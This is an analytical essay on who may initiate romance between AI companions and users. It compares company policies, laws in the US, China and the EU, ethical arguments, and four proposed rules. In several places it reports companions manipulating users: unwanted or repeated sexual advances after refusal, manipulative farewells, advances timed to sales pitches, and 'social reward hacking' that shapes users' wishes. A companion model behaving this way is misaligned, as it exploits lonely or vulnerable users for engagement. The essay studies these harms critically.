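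xAI restricts adults less. The instructions for Grok that it published in 2025 told the model it had no restrictions on adult sexual content unless other instructions added some. The company's acceptable-use policy prohibits sexualising children and making pornographic depictions of real people. A character like Ani could make an unprompted advance to an adult without breaking either rule.

Meta has an unusually exact rule about when a character can start a conversation, but not about when it can start a romance. In July 2025 Meta confirmed that characters made with its AI Studio could message people first, but only within 14 days of a conversation the user had begun, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the character had to stop. Treating silence as a refusal is sensible, and an operator could treat unanswered flirtation the same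 way. The five-message minimum is less reassuring, because a user can send five messages about a recipe without wanting any intimacy.

Meta has become more restrictive with minors and more permissive with adults. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Muse, its new agent for adults, permits conversations on adult themes.

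Character.AI prohibits explicit sexual content but allows romance. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. A character's author can still write a greeting in which the character is already in love, so the platform's rules let the author decide whether the character initiates the romance. If the court approves the sale of the company, the new owner will be able to change these rules.

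### Replika's change of mind in 2023

An operator that restricts content to solve a problem with initiative can also block intimacy that users start, as happened with Replika. In early February 2023, Italy ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and the lack of any real age check. Replika's restriction on erotic role-play, however, applied to users everywhere. Chatbots that had played the role of lovers began changing the subject when their users became affectionate.

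Many users had paid for a romantic subscription, and some considered themselves married. They said their companions had turned cold overnight, and the moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March the company's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could go back to the earlier version, but newer users could not.

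The reviewers who had felt harassed wanted the companion to stop making advances. Replika's filter also stopped it from accepting users' advances, so even users who had always initiated intimacy themselves lost it. A rule that only stopped the companion from initiating would have dealt with the harassment complaints and left existing relationships alone. It might not have satisfied the Italian authority, whose main concern was that children could use the app at all.

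After the partial reversal, whether someone could have an erotic relationship depended on when they had signed up. This was a reasonable way to repair a broken promise, but a poor basis for a lasting policy, because a sign-up date has nothing to do with a person's age or what they want.

### California and New York

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not. Operators must also have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, and from July 2027 they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

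When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not ban a written romance between a chatbot and a fifteen-year-old, and for adults it does not restrict romance or who initiates it.

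An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators dropped the provision. It would have come closer than anything else in the law to limiting a companion's initiative, because an affection score that unlocks a flirtatious character could well have counted as such a reward.

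New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Operators must also have a procedure for responding when users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

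New York is the only one of these jurisdictions whose law mentions initiative, and it does so only in defining an AI companion. The definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, keep up a dialogue about personal matters, and ask unprompted emotional questions. It appears to require all three, so an operator might argue that the law doesn't cover a companion that makes sexual advances but never asks such questions.

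### What China's measures actually ban

Press accounts conflict on whether China's new measures ban AI romance or ban encouraging emotional dependence. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that the measures, which five government bodies issued in April 2026, came into force on 15 July.

Article 14 of China's rules, in the full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), forbids operators to offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. It contains no such ban for adults, so an adult in China may have an AI girlfriend. State media reported from the start that the ban applied to minors, both in CGTN (2026) and in Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*.

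Article 8's ban on encouraging dependence protects users of every age. Operators may not pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. Both the translation and the English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) link these conditions, so a regulator would probably have to show all three, which would be hard for one unprompted "I love you". The same article bans pornographic content, so a sexual exchange can be illegal even if an adult user asks for it.

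Article 10 may matter more to designers. It bars operators from running a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. A regulator would have a stronger case under this article with evidence that a company trained its characters to declare love because that kept people subscribed than with the conversations alone.

After every two hours of continuous use, operators must also remind people how long they have been talking. They must warn those who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. Manipulative farewells like those De Freitas and colleagues found on five commercial apps would be hard to defend under that rule. A companion that declared its love just as the user was leaving could also break the rule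 because of the timing, regardless of who declared love first.

The measures cover services that imitate a person and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and similar products without such interaction. It is somewhat unclear whether they cover a general assistant that some people use for work and others treat as a romantic partner. Latham & Watkins think the measures probably don't apply to foreign services. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when someone's life or health has been harmed, but regulators can also order a service to close.

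Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the California and New York laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. Xin argues that American legislators treat users as rational adults who may choose how intimate to be with a machine, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and try to protect their relationships with other people. This contrast is fair for the duties on dependence but weaker for romance, since both countries allow adults to have an AI partner and neither restricts who initiates intimacy.

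### Europe's disclosure rule, Italy's fine and Apple's rating

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A companion that meets this requirement can still tell a user it loves them in the first message. The requirement does little for people who already know they are talking to an AI, since they can become attached anyway.

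The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Another ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Either ban could apply to a companion that used declarations of love to get money from a desperate person. An ordinary unwanted advance is unlikely to meet the standard of significant harm.

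Italy's case against Replika ended in a €5 million fine, which the data protection authority announced in May 2025. The authority found that the company behind Replika lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, explained its practices poorly and failed to check users' ages. It also opened an inquiry into how the company trained its model. The authority enforces data protection law, so it could have imposed the fine even if Replika had produced no sexual content, although the fine is sometimes described as a penalty for sexual chatbots.

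From January 2027, Apple's App Store will give romantic companion apps an 18+ rating. Parents will be able to use Apple's controls to keep these apps off a child's phone, but the rating doesn't restrict the messages an app sends to adults. It also applies only if the app is classed as a romantic companion. A teenager could still open the same service in a browser or use a general assistant for romance.

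### Why minors can't set the limit

There is a case for letting adult users lead, because an adult who flirts has given some evidence of wanting intimacy and has the right to decide. A fourteen-year-old may give equally clear evidence but doesn't have that right. If a model matched a child's level of intimacy, a curious child could raise the limit by testing it. The strictest rules therefore forbid romance with minors no matter who starts it, much as therapists must neither make advances to clients nor accept advances from them.

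OpenAI has tightened its rules for users under 18. Its earlier principles called for extra care over romantic or sexualised role-play. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT that should not use any romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or is conscious. It should also avoid terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A company representative told The Next Web that the model should not call itself a friend (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*).

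These limits cover much more than sex. A message such as "I'm always here for you, because you matter to me" would rate as friendly on the five-level scale, but it suggests feelings and could encourage dependence. Altman has called emotional overreliance on ChatGPT "a really common thing" among young people (Fortune, 2026).

A written rule does not guarantee how a product will behave. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media for children, found that the teen version of ChatGPT failed in five key areas. It did, however, refuse explicit sexual role-play in the tests described earlier.

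### What uncertain ages mean for adults

OpenAI puts users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates from their use that they are under 18. Adults misjudged by the system can verify their age to get out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. The system will mistake some adults for teens and some teens for adults, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

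Suppose that a service has 900 adult users and 100 teenagers. Its system correctly spots 90 of the teenagers and mistakes 45 adults for teenagers. A third of the 135 people in the teen version are then adults, while ten teenagers remain in the adult one. If the operator makes the system more cautious, it might catch 98 teenagers but misclassify 135 adults, and most people in the teen version would now be adults. (These figures are invented, and OpenAI's real error rates may be much better.)

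If a program mistakes an adult ChatGPT user for a minor, the error is a nuisance for someone who uses it to plan meals but more serious for a woman who has had a romance with it for a year. Her companion suddenly won't use her pet name or call itself her friend. She can fix this by proving her age, but she may have to connect her identity to a record of her most private conversations.

Operators have to decide how to treat adults who refuse to verify their age. OpenAI has indicated that it will choose the teen experience when in doubt. That is defensible for sexual content, since an adult who goes without it for a few days loses less than a child might by seeing it. It is harder on users who already have a relationship with a companion, as Replika's users found in 2023. An operator could soften the change by explaining the reason outside the persona, so that users don't think their partner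 has stopped loving them.

Errors in age checks also give operators a reason to stop the model from initiating intimacy, even in the adult version. In the first example, ten teenagers are still in that version. If the model may make unprompted advances, any of them could receive one while asking for help with homework. Allowing it only to follow the user's lead would protect the teenagers who never flirt. The model would still flirt back with those who do, so this limit reduces the harm from failed age checks, but operators would still need the checks.

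### The rules side by side

| Rule | What may be said | Who may hear it | Who may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | No erotica, with exceptions | Separate rules for under-18s | Model may not flirt proactively |
| ChatGPT for Teens | No romantic language or implied feelings | Covers users known or estimated to be under 18 | Romance barred whoever starts |
| Anthropic's constitution and usage policy | No erotic chats; reliance must serve the user | Adults | No explicit limit |
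| xAI's 2025 rules for Grok | Few limits on adult sexual content | No sexualisation of children | No limit |
| Meta's rules | Adult themes allowed in Muse | Muse for adults; teenagers' access to characters suspended in January 2026 | Limits on unprompted messages, not on flirtation |
| Character.AI's rules | No explicit sexual content | Open-ended chat for adults only | No limit |
| Replika after March 2023 | Erotic role-play restricted | Earlier version open to those who joined before February 2023 | No limit |
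| California's SB 243 | For known minors, no explicit images or direct sexual encouragement | No ban on minors' use | No limit |
| New York's companion law | Must disclose that it is an AI | No limit | Unprompted emotional questions help define the product |
| China's 2026 measures | No pornography; no inducing dependence | No virtual partners for minors | No limit for adults |
| EU's AI Act | Must disclose that it is an AI; no harmful manipulation | Extra protection for vulnerable groups | No limit |
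| Italy's fine on Replika | No limit | Penalised missing age checks | No limit |
| Apple's rating, from January 2027 | No limit | 18+ for romantic companion apps | No limit |

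## Four possible rules and the arguments for them

Most laws and company policies don't specify who may start a romance between an adult and a model, so operators have to choose their own rule. There are four main options.

1. Under the no-romance rule, the model neither starts romantic or sexual exchanges nor joins in them.
2. Under the matching rule, the model may go as far as the user has gone, and no further.
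3. Under the prior-permission rule, the model may take the initiative within limits that an adult user has set in advance and can withdraw. A user who has set nothing gets the matching rule.
4. Under the free-initiative rule, the model may escalate unasked, as a human partner might, and must stop when the user says so.

A model may ask about someone's week under any of these rules, which differ only from flirtation upwards.

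No large operator appears to hold the no-romance rule for adults. OpenAI applies it to teenagers, and therapists apply it to their clients. Replika came close to it in February 2023, when its characters began rejecting users' affection. OpenAI's Model Spec is closest to the matching rule, although its ban on erotica means the model can't always match the user. Among researchers, Namvarpour and colleagues are closest to the prior-permission rule, because they would have users set limits at the start and withdraw consent at any time. xAI and Character.AI are closest to free initiative, because they don't limit who starts.

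According to its unhappy reviewers, Replika continued its advances after people had said no, which even the free-initiative rule forbids. So someone who favours that rule has to defend only the first advance.

### Whether the user would welcome it

The argument from consent is the most familiar case against model-led escalation.

1. A romantic or sexual advance is acceptable only if whoever makes it has good reason to think it welcome.
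2. A companion model often has no such reason, since it has only the user's text to go on.
3. So a companion model should not make advances that the user has not invited.

One objection is that people also make advances without knowing whether they are welcome. A man who asks a colleague to dinner doesn't know what she will say, and few couples would ever get together if people had to be sure first. The usual reply is that an app can make unwanted advances to far more people than one person can. If an app with 10 million users misreads 1% of them (both figures are invented) and makes one advance to each user, 100,000 people get an advance they didn't want.

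Scale alone doesn't settle the question, though. If ten million people each asked somebody to dinner, the same error rate would also produce 100,000 mistakes, and nobody would ban dinner invitations. But each of those people risks embarrassment and so tends to look for signs first, and none of them could have prevented anyone else's mistake. An operator makes one decision for all 10 million users and knows beforehand roughly how many advances will go wrong. It could also easily ask users in the settings whether they want advances.

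The share of a model's advances that are unwelcome depends heavily on the product. As an invented example, suppose a model correctly predicts nine times out of ten whether someone would welcome an advance, and makes one whenever it predicts yes. If 50 of 1,000 people using a general assistant would welcome an advance, the model makes 45 welcome advances and 95 unwelcome ones (about two thirds unwelcome). On a romance app where 800 of 1,000 people would welcome one, the same model makes 720 welcome advances and 20 unwelcome ones (under 3% unwelcome). A first move that is tolerable on a romance app could therefore be a serious mistake in a general assistant.

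Reddit posts about AI romance suggest that an accuracy of nine in ten is generous for real models. *Technically Love* (2026), an analysis of such posts, put 665 of them (20.2%) in a group about risky or undesired behaviour. Among people who wrote about the sexual side of the relationship, few thought the chatbot had judged it well, and many reported sudden or exaggerated advances. People post more when something has gone wrong, so we can't calculate an error rate from these posts.

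The argument from consent is strong against advances to people who have given no sign of wanting them, but it doesn't apply to advances the user has asked for.

### Whether the model means it

A second argument concerns honesty.

1. Someone who says "I want you" tells the listener that they have a desire.
2. A companion model may have no such desire, and its operator can't vouch for one.
3. It is wrong to draw people into a relationship with statements that nobody has grounds to believe.
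4. So a companion model should not volunteer declarations of love or desire.

Many users would reply that they know they are taking part in a fiction. The philosopher Kendall Walton, in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), compared fiction to a children's game in which every tree stump counts as a bear. A child who shouts "a bear!" is not lying. Several of Pang and colleagues' interviewees described their romances in similar terms. One knew that her partner was "just a server sitting somewhere" but said the butterflies in her stomach were real. Another said you have to play along, because analysing the algorithm ruins the romance. A member of the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied regularly questioned a companion about the code behind his answers, and reported that this "only made my feelings stronger, weirdly".

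On another view, the model's sincerity hardly matters. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that these relationships are significant mainly because users perceive that they are in one, and that whether the AI feels anything in return is largely irrelevant.

That is a sensible way to study the effects on users, but it doesn't answer the charge of dishonesty, because a false statement can have large effects. The better answer to the shared-fiction objection is that users must have agreed to the fiction. The model's "I missed you" belongs to the story when a user has written "you're a sailor and I'm waiting at the dock", but not when a user has asked for help with a tax form. A model that initiates intimacy often does so before any story exists.

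Knowing that something is a fiction may also protect people less than they expect. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. A user can believe that a companion feels nothing and still react to its affection as if it were real. Belief can also waver. One young woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed almost stopped talking to her companion because she kept wondering whether he "genuinely" liked her or had just been programmed to.

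*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) draws on the philosopher Alain Badiou, who thought that a declaration of love gets its meaning partly from the chance that it will fail. A model has nothing to lose if the user says no, so on Badiou's account its declaration lacks some of that meaning, however well it is worded.

If "I love you" is empty when the model says it first, it is just as empty when the model says it back, so anyone who fully accepts this argument should favour the no-romance rule. Most people who use the argument don't intend that conclusion. Anyone who accepts the reply from fiction can allow the model to say it in either case, provided the user has knowingly entered the story.

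### Whether the operator should be the judge

The third argument is about money.

1. An operator can profit when users become more attached to its companion.
2. A well-timed advance can make a user more attached.
3. Whoever profits from deepening a bond should not also decide when to deepen it.
4. So operators should not let their models escalate unasked.

Muldoon and Parke make the fullest case for the first premise. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which people come to a companion app to feel less lonely, but the app earns more from those who stay dependent on it. They report that some users received unprompted messages about "exploring a connection that blurs the lines between friendship and romance". Others got a voice message with a note that sending it felt "a bit intimate", and this advance was also a sales pitch, because they had to pay to hear the message.

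One fair objection is that most businesses profit when customers enjoy themselves, and nobody minds a restaurant recommending the pudding. Muldoon and Parke accept that a company and its users share some interests, since people pay for what they value. They think those interests diverge when more attachment means less wellbeing. The UK trials described earlier give this some support, since the warmer models increased attachment without improving health.

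How far the interests diverge depends on how the operator makes money. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At those rates, someone who talks to a companion for two hours every day brings in $1.80 a month from subscriptions, or $9 with advertising. An operator that sells advertising gains from every extra hour, while one that charges a flat subscription needs people to stay subscribed but gains nothing directly from longer use. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), a law article, objects to all advertising inside companions' conversations because users bring expectations of intimacy and trust to them.

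The argument is weaker for general assistants. Muldoon and Parke exclude them because the companies that make them have different incentives. A company that makes a tax-form assistant, for example, probably doesn't depend on flirtation for its income.

A conflict of interest is usually a reason to let someone else decide. An operator could leave the decision to the user, and could separate payment from intimacy by never showing an offer during or just after an advance. The matching rule needs the same protection, because a companion that may only follow the user's lead can still hint until the user makes the first move, and the operator earns as much from a romance that began that way.

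### Whether the relationship created the wish

The last of the four arguments against model-led escalation is the hardest to assess.

1. A person's consent justifies an advance only if the wish behind it is sufficiently their own.
2. Repeated advances can create the wish to receive them.
3. So a user's later acceptance cannot justify the advances that produced it.

For example, a man uses a companion app for quizzes, and it ends every conversation by calling him "love". He finds this silly in the first week, but by the sixth he would miss it. When the operator sends out a survey, he ticks the box for more affection. The operator now has a record of a wish that its product helped create.

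Kirk and colleagues see this as a general problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Engineers have often assumed that people's preferences are fixed and that the system's task is to learn them. But in a long relationship, the system also influences the preferences it is learning. The researchers coin the term "social reward hacking" for cases in which an AI uses social cues to shape what a person wants, so that it scores well on short-term measures, such as conversation length, while harming the person's long-term wellbeing. They open with a blogger who wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked", after falling in love with a chatbot without expecting or wanting to.

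But human courtship also creates desires. Many happily married people felt little attraction on the first date, and people don't generally treat their consent as invalid for that reason. Kirk and colleagues admit it is hard to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence.

They do suggest asking, as a partial test, whether people would still endorse what happened if they understood how it came about. The woman who was glad to be called "my human partner" would probably pass. The man with the quizzes might not, if he learned that the operator had tried four endearments on users like him and chosen the one that kept them engaged longest. A human suitor usually can't try endearments on thousands of other people and compare the results.

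This argument also counts against the matching rule. A companion that never flirts can still be so attentive that the user falls in love with it, and the UK trials found that warmth alone made people keener on AI companionship. A user who makes the first move has shown what they want now, which matters a good deal, but the product may have helped create that desire.

If an operator asks for prior permission on the first day, the companion has had no chance to influence the user, but the user doesn't know what they are agreeing to. After three months the user does know, but by then the companion may have influenced their answer. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices change people in ways they can't foresee, so neither the earlier nor the later self is an ideal judge. An operator could at least ask at both times and treat a no at either time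 as a refusal.

### Being wanted

The best argument for letting a model go first starts from what people want from a romance.

1. Many people want a partner who wants them, as well as one who responds to them.
2. Part of the evidence that someone wants you is that they sometimes make the first move.
3. So a companion that only ever follows cannot give these people what they came for.

Users' accounts support the first two premises. A man in Pang and colleagues' study said that his companion "actively seeks my attention", for example by asking whether he would like to see a new film, and that this made the companion seem to really exist. Six participants had deleted all of their companion's instructions because they wanted a partner who acted independently. One of them had come to feel that even giving the companion a prompt was like bullying him. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people,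 four of whom said that their companion had abruptly called them "wife" or "husband", or had called itself their boyfriend. These four regarded this as the start of the relationship. None of the 13 had set out to find one. The study would not have included people who disliked being called "wife" and closed the app.

A sceptic will say that the model doesn't want anyone, so when it makes the first move, the user only seems to be wanted. The sceptic may add that arranging the move beforehand spoils even that appearance, because an advance you have requested is not very flattering.

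The second point is weaker than it looks. One woman in Pang and colleagues' study had modelled her companion on a man who had rejected her, and had written in the companion's instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked to be his girlfriend, he said no, and it hurt as if a real person had turned her down. If an arranged rejection can hurt, an arranged advance can probably please, especially when the user doesn't know the day or the words. Arranged advances may not work for everyone, though. Lee and colleagues found that some people were reluctant to steer their companions at all, and they would dislike a page of permissions.

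Much of what these users describe, such as suggesting a film, is friendly and not an escalation, so a companion may do it under any of the four rules. The argument shows that companions should take some initiative, but it gives a reason for romantic initiative only where the user wants romance.

### Bad habits

A second argument for initiative concerns what users learn.

1. People who get used to a partner who only obeys may come to expect obedience from human partners.
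2. A companion that acts on its own would give them practice with someone else's wishes.
3. So companions should sometimes take the lead.

Some users treat their companions this way. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he would announce an intimate conversation and the companion would agree. Another said he mostly told his companion what he wanted and never really asked how she felt. Muldoon and Parke worry that female companions who are always accommodating will reinforce unequal expectations of women. A woman in Pang and colleagues' study, who often scolded her companion and enjoyed his apologies, said she had become more selfish with her friends.

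The evidence that habits carry over is thin because it is mostly self-reported, and the effect could instead be helpful. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that an AI partner might let people with social anxiety or past trauma practise safely before looking for a human partner.

Even if bad habits carry over, having the companion make advances is a poor remedy. A companion that always initiates sex is always available, which teaches the user to take a partner's desire for granted. Users would learn more from a companion that sometimes declined. *Automating Sexual Injustice* (2026), which concerns sex robots in female form, recommends that robots respond to communication instead of simple commands, and that they sometimes refuse in ways no user can override. Inspectors would test for an override and count any they found as a design failure. This proposal is compatible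 with the matching rule, which limits how far a model may go but never requires it to go that far.

### Adults' own fictions

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the argument from autonomy in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may restrict adults to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good.

1. Adults may choose their own fictions, including ones that other people find foolish or sad.
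2. A romance in which the companion takes the lead is a fiction of this kind.
3. So operators and governments should not deny it to adults who choose it.

A critic can object that a companion, unlike a novel, adapts to one person, remembers their weak points and may make money when they continue the story. These differences justify clear information, easy ways to stop and limits on selling. They are a weaker reason for a complete ban, since adults are allowed to choose other activities that share some of these features, such as hiring a personal trainer or playing poker.

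Bans also have practical drawbacks. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study got around restrictions by moving their companion to another company or using code words, such as "glow" for "love". A no-romance rule at one company would lead some determined users to switch to companies with fewer safeguards.

This argument depends on the user having chosen the fiction, so it doesn't support an advance on someone who hasn't. It is a good argument for prior permission and against applying the no-romance rule to every adult. People sometimes use it to defend free initiative, but it supports only an adult's right to choose a companion with free initiative after learning what that means.

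### Who does the work

The remaining argument for initiative is more modest.

1. Under strict matching, the user must make every move towards intimacy.
2. This is tiring, and for shy people it may be impossible.
3. So the model should share the work.

A woman who talked to Claude told Chen and Hiniker that she needed someone to understand her without her having to spell everything out, and that most people don't like guessing. Another woman, angry with her companion, said she was going to bed and wished him goodnight. He matched her exactly by wishing her goodnight too, which upset her more.

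But this work has a purpose, because a user who has to write one flirtatious sentence before the companion flirts gives better evidence of wanting it than guesswork could. The effort is also small compared with courting a person, and several of Chen and Hiniker's participants liked companions because they required so little effort. All four rules would have let the companion of the woman who said goodnight ask her what was wrong.

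The argument does have force for someone who wants romance but is too embarrassed to begin. But a setting they can choose in private, without saying anything to a character, would help them more than a model that guesses what they want.

### How matching and prior permission would work

An operator that adopts either of the two middle rules has to settle some details. The periods in this table are suggestions, since no research shows which would be best.

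| Working part | Matching rule | Prior-permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| How the user gives permission | By introducing or clearly accepting a level of intimacy, or by choosing a plainly labelled romantic persona | By choosing specific limits in the settings, outside the story, after an age check |
| How long it lasts | For the conversation, and for two weeks after the user last confirmed it | For three months, with a first review after one week |
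| What "stop" resets | The limit drops to friendly, unless the user names another level | The scene ends, and the permission lapses until the user restores it |
| What the app must remember | Separate limits for romance and sex, when the user last confirmed them, and every refusal | The same, plus the permission's exact terms and end date |
| Whether the model may ask before escalating | No | Yes, once, within the limits, and silence means no |

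The hard part of the matching rule is deciding what counts as permission. Kieserman and colleagues describe a Character.AI character whose text established only that the user had moved in with some roommates and what the roommates' sexuality was. They suspected that the creator had romance in mind but did not feel able to label the character intimate. If trained researchers aren't sure, choosing that character can't count as permission, and the roommates should stay friendly until the user does something more.

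When a companion asks "may I kiss you?" or whether the user would be its partner, the question is already an advance. The user has to answer, and may find it awkward to say no to a character they like. Forbidding a matching model to ask such questions may seem harsh, but the model can still ask about a level the user has already reached, for instance whether they want to keep joking or talk seriously. The operator can also put a neutral question to every adult at sign-up, because a question on a settings page doesn't come from someone who seems to have feelings.

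Namvarpour and colleagues offer a useful standard for prior permission, the feminist idea of affirmative consent, which must be voluntary, informed, specific, "revertible" (the person can take it back) and unburdensome. A single switch marked "romantic mode" is not specific. A user might instead allow the companion to flirt and to say it has missed them, forbid it to start anything sexual, and rule out all of this whenever they mention their father. Namvarpour and colleagues also distinguish soft limits, which the companion could approach after asking, from hard limits, which it could never approach.

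"Voluntary" and "unburdensome" also restrict what the operator may sell. If longer memory comes only with romantic mode, some people will accept the romance to keep a companion that remembers them. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that people who depend on an app for emotional support may put up with behaviour they dislike, and compare this to harassment at work. Users should therefore lose nothing by refusing, including the companion's warmth.

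Both rules need more than one way to say no, because someone who writes "stop" may want to cancel a romance, but someone who writes "not tonight" doesn't. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest a traffic-light signal. Amber could hold the companion at its present level for the rest of the conversation, and red could end the scene and reset the limit. The app should treat an unclear message as red, because a user who meant amber can easily correct it.

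The record of limits should be separate from the summary of the story, and the app should include it in the text given to the model for every reply. Users should be able to read and correct it. It also needs to move with the companion, because if someone copies two years of love letters to another company's model without the list of refusals, the companion will have a record of the romance but not of its limits.

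### The same five cases under each rule

| Case | No-romance | Matching | Prior-permission | Free-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely user of a general assistant | Supports, never flirts | Supports, flirts only if the user does | Same as matching, as the user has set nothing | May flirt or declare love |
| Adult who asks a romantic persona to take the lead | Declines | Leads, but only at the level the user named | Leads within the saved limits | Leads, and may go further |
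| User in grief | Comforts | Comforts, unless the user seeks more | Comforts, if the permission has a pause | May turn comfort into an advance |
| User who said no last week | Never raises it | Waits for the user to raise it | Waits for the user to restore the permission | May try again |
| User of uncertain age | No change needed | Must switch to no-romance | Must switch to no-romance | Must switch to no-romance |

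The lonely user has moved to a new city and tells a general assistant that the evenings are unbearable. Only the free initiative rule would let the assistant respond with an advance. The case for that rule is weakest here, because few users of a general assistant would welcome an advance and loneliness is no evidence that this person would. The other three rules differ only if the user flirts. A no-romance assistant would then decline, which might feel like another rejection. A matching assistant could flirt back, which might deepen a dependence that is already forming. The matching rule doesn't require it to, and an assistant that has been someone's only company for months has good reason to hold back.

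An adult who tells a romantic persona to take the lead has escalated the intimacy themselves, so a model that follows the matching rule may kiss first in that conversation's story. It must not make the scene sexual, because the user asked for romance. Matching and prior permission therefore differ less in practice than their names suggest. Under matching, the request covers only that conversation and the model needs a new request after a gap, whereas under prior permission a single request also lets the model initiate in later conversations. Free initiative would let the model decide that "take the lead" included sex, and guesses of that sort led to complaints from people who had paid for Replika's romantic setting.

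In the third case, a woman's brother died on Sunday, but the permission to flirt that she gave her companion in the summer is still in effect. The prior-permission rule therefore needs to suspend permission when the user mentions a bereavement or a crisis, and restore it only when the user returns to romance. The matching rule handles this case better, provided the model matches the present conversation and not last week's. A no-romance model would never flirt with her while she was grieving, but it also couldn't role-play holding her if she asked.

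Some grieving users talk to a companion based on the person they have lost. A participant in Pang and colleagues' study built one based on a dead family member, and one of its replies made her break down in tears while crossing a street. If a widow gave a companion her husband's name and manner, the label "husband" would normally permit romance from the first message. She might want that, or she might only want to hear him complain about the garden. The model could not predict which, and an unprompted love scene could be very painful, so a companion based on someone who has died should start as friendly, whatever its label.

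The free-initiative rule requires the model to stop when a user refuses but doesn't specify for how long, which matters for the user who said no last week. A human suitor might reasonably ask again months later if the other person seemed to have changed their mind, but the rule wouldn't prevent a companion from asking every week. Defenders of free initiative could fix most of this problem by making every refusal last until the user reverses it. The rule would then differ from matching mainly in allowing one unrequested advance. If the user flirts again this week, a model under either middle rule may respond at the same level, but under prior permission it still may not initiate. All of this depends on the app having stored the refusal.

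Minors can't set the limit, so when a user's age is uncertain, every operator has to apply the no-romance rule until it knows more, whichever rule it otherwise follows. The operator should check the user's age outside the story rather than leave the model to find out by chatting. When a member of Kieserman and colleagues' team asked a Character.AI character how old it was, the conversation quickly took on intimate undertones. If the check shows that the user is an adult, the operator should restore all their refusals and any permissions that haven't expired.
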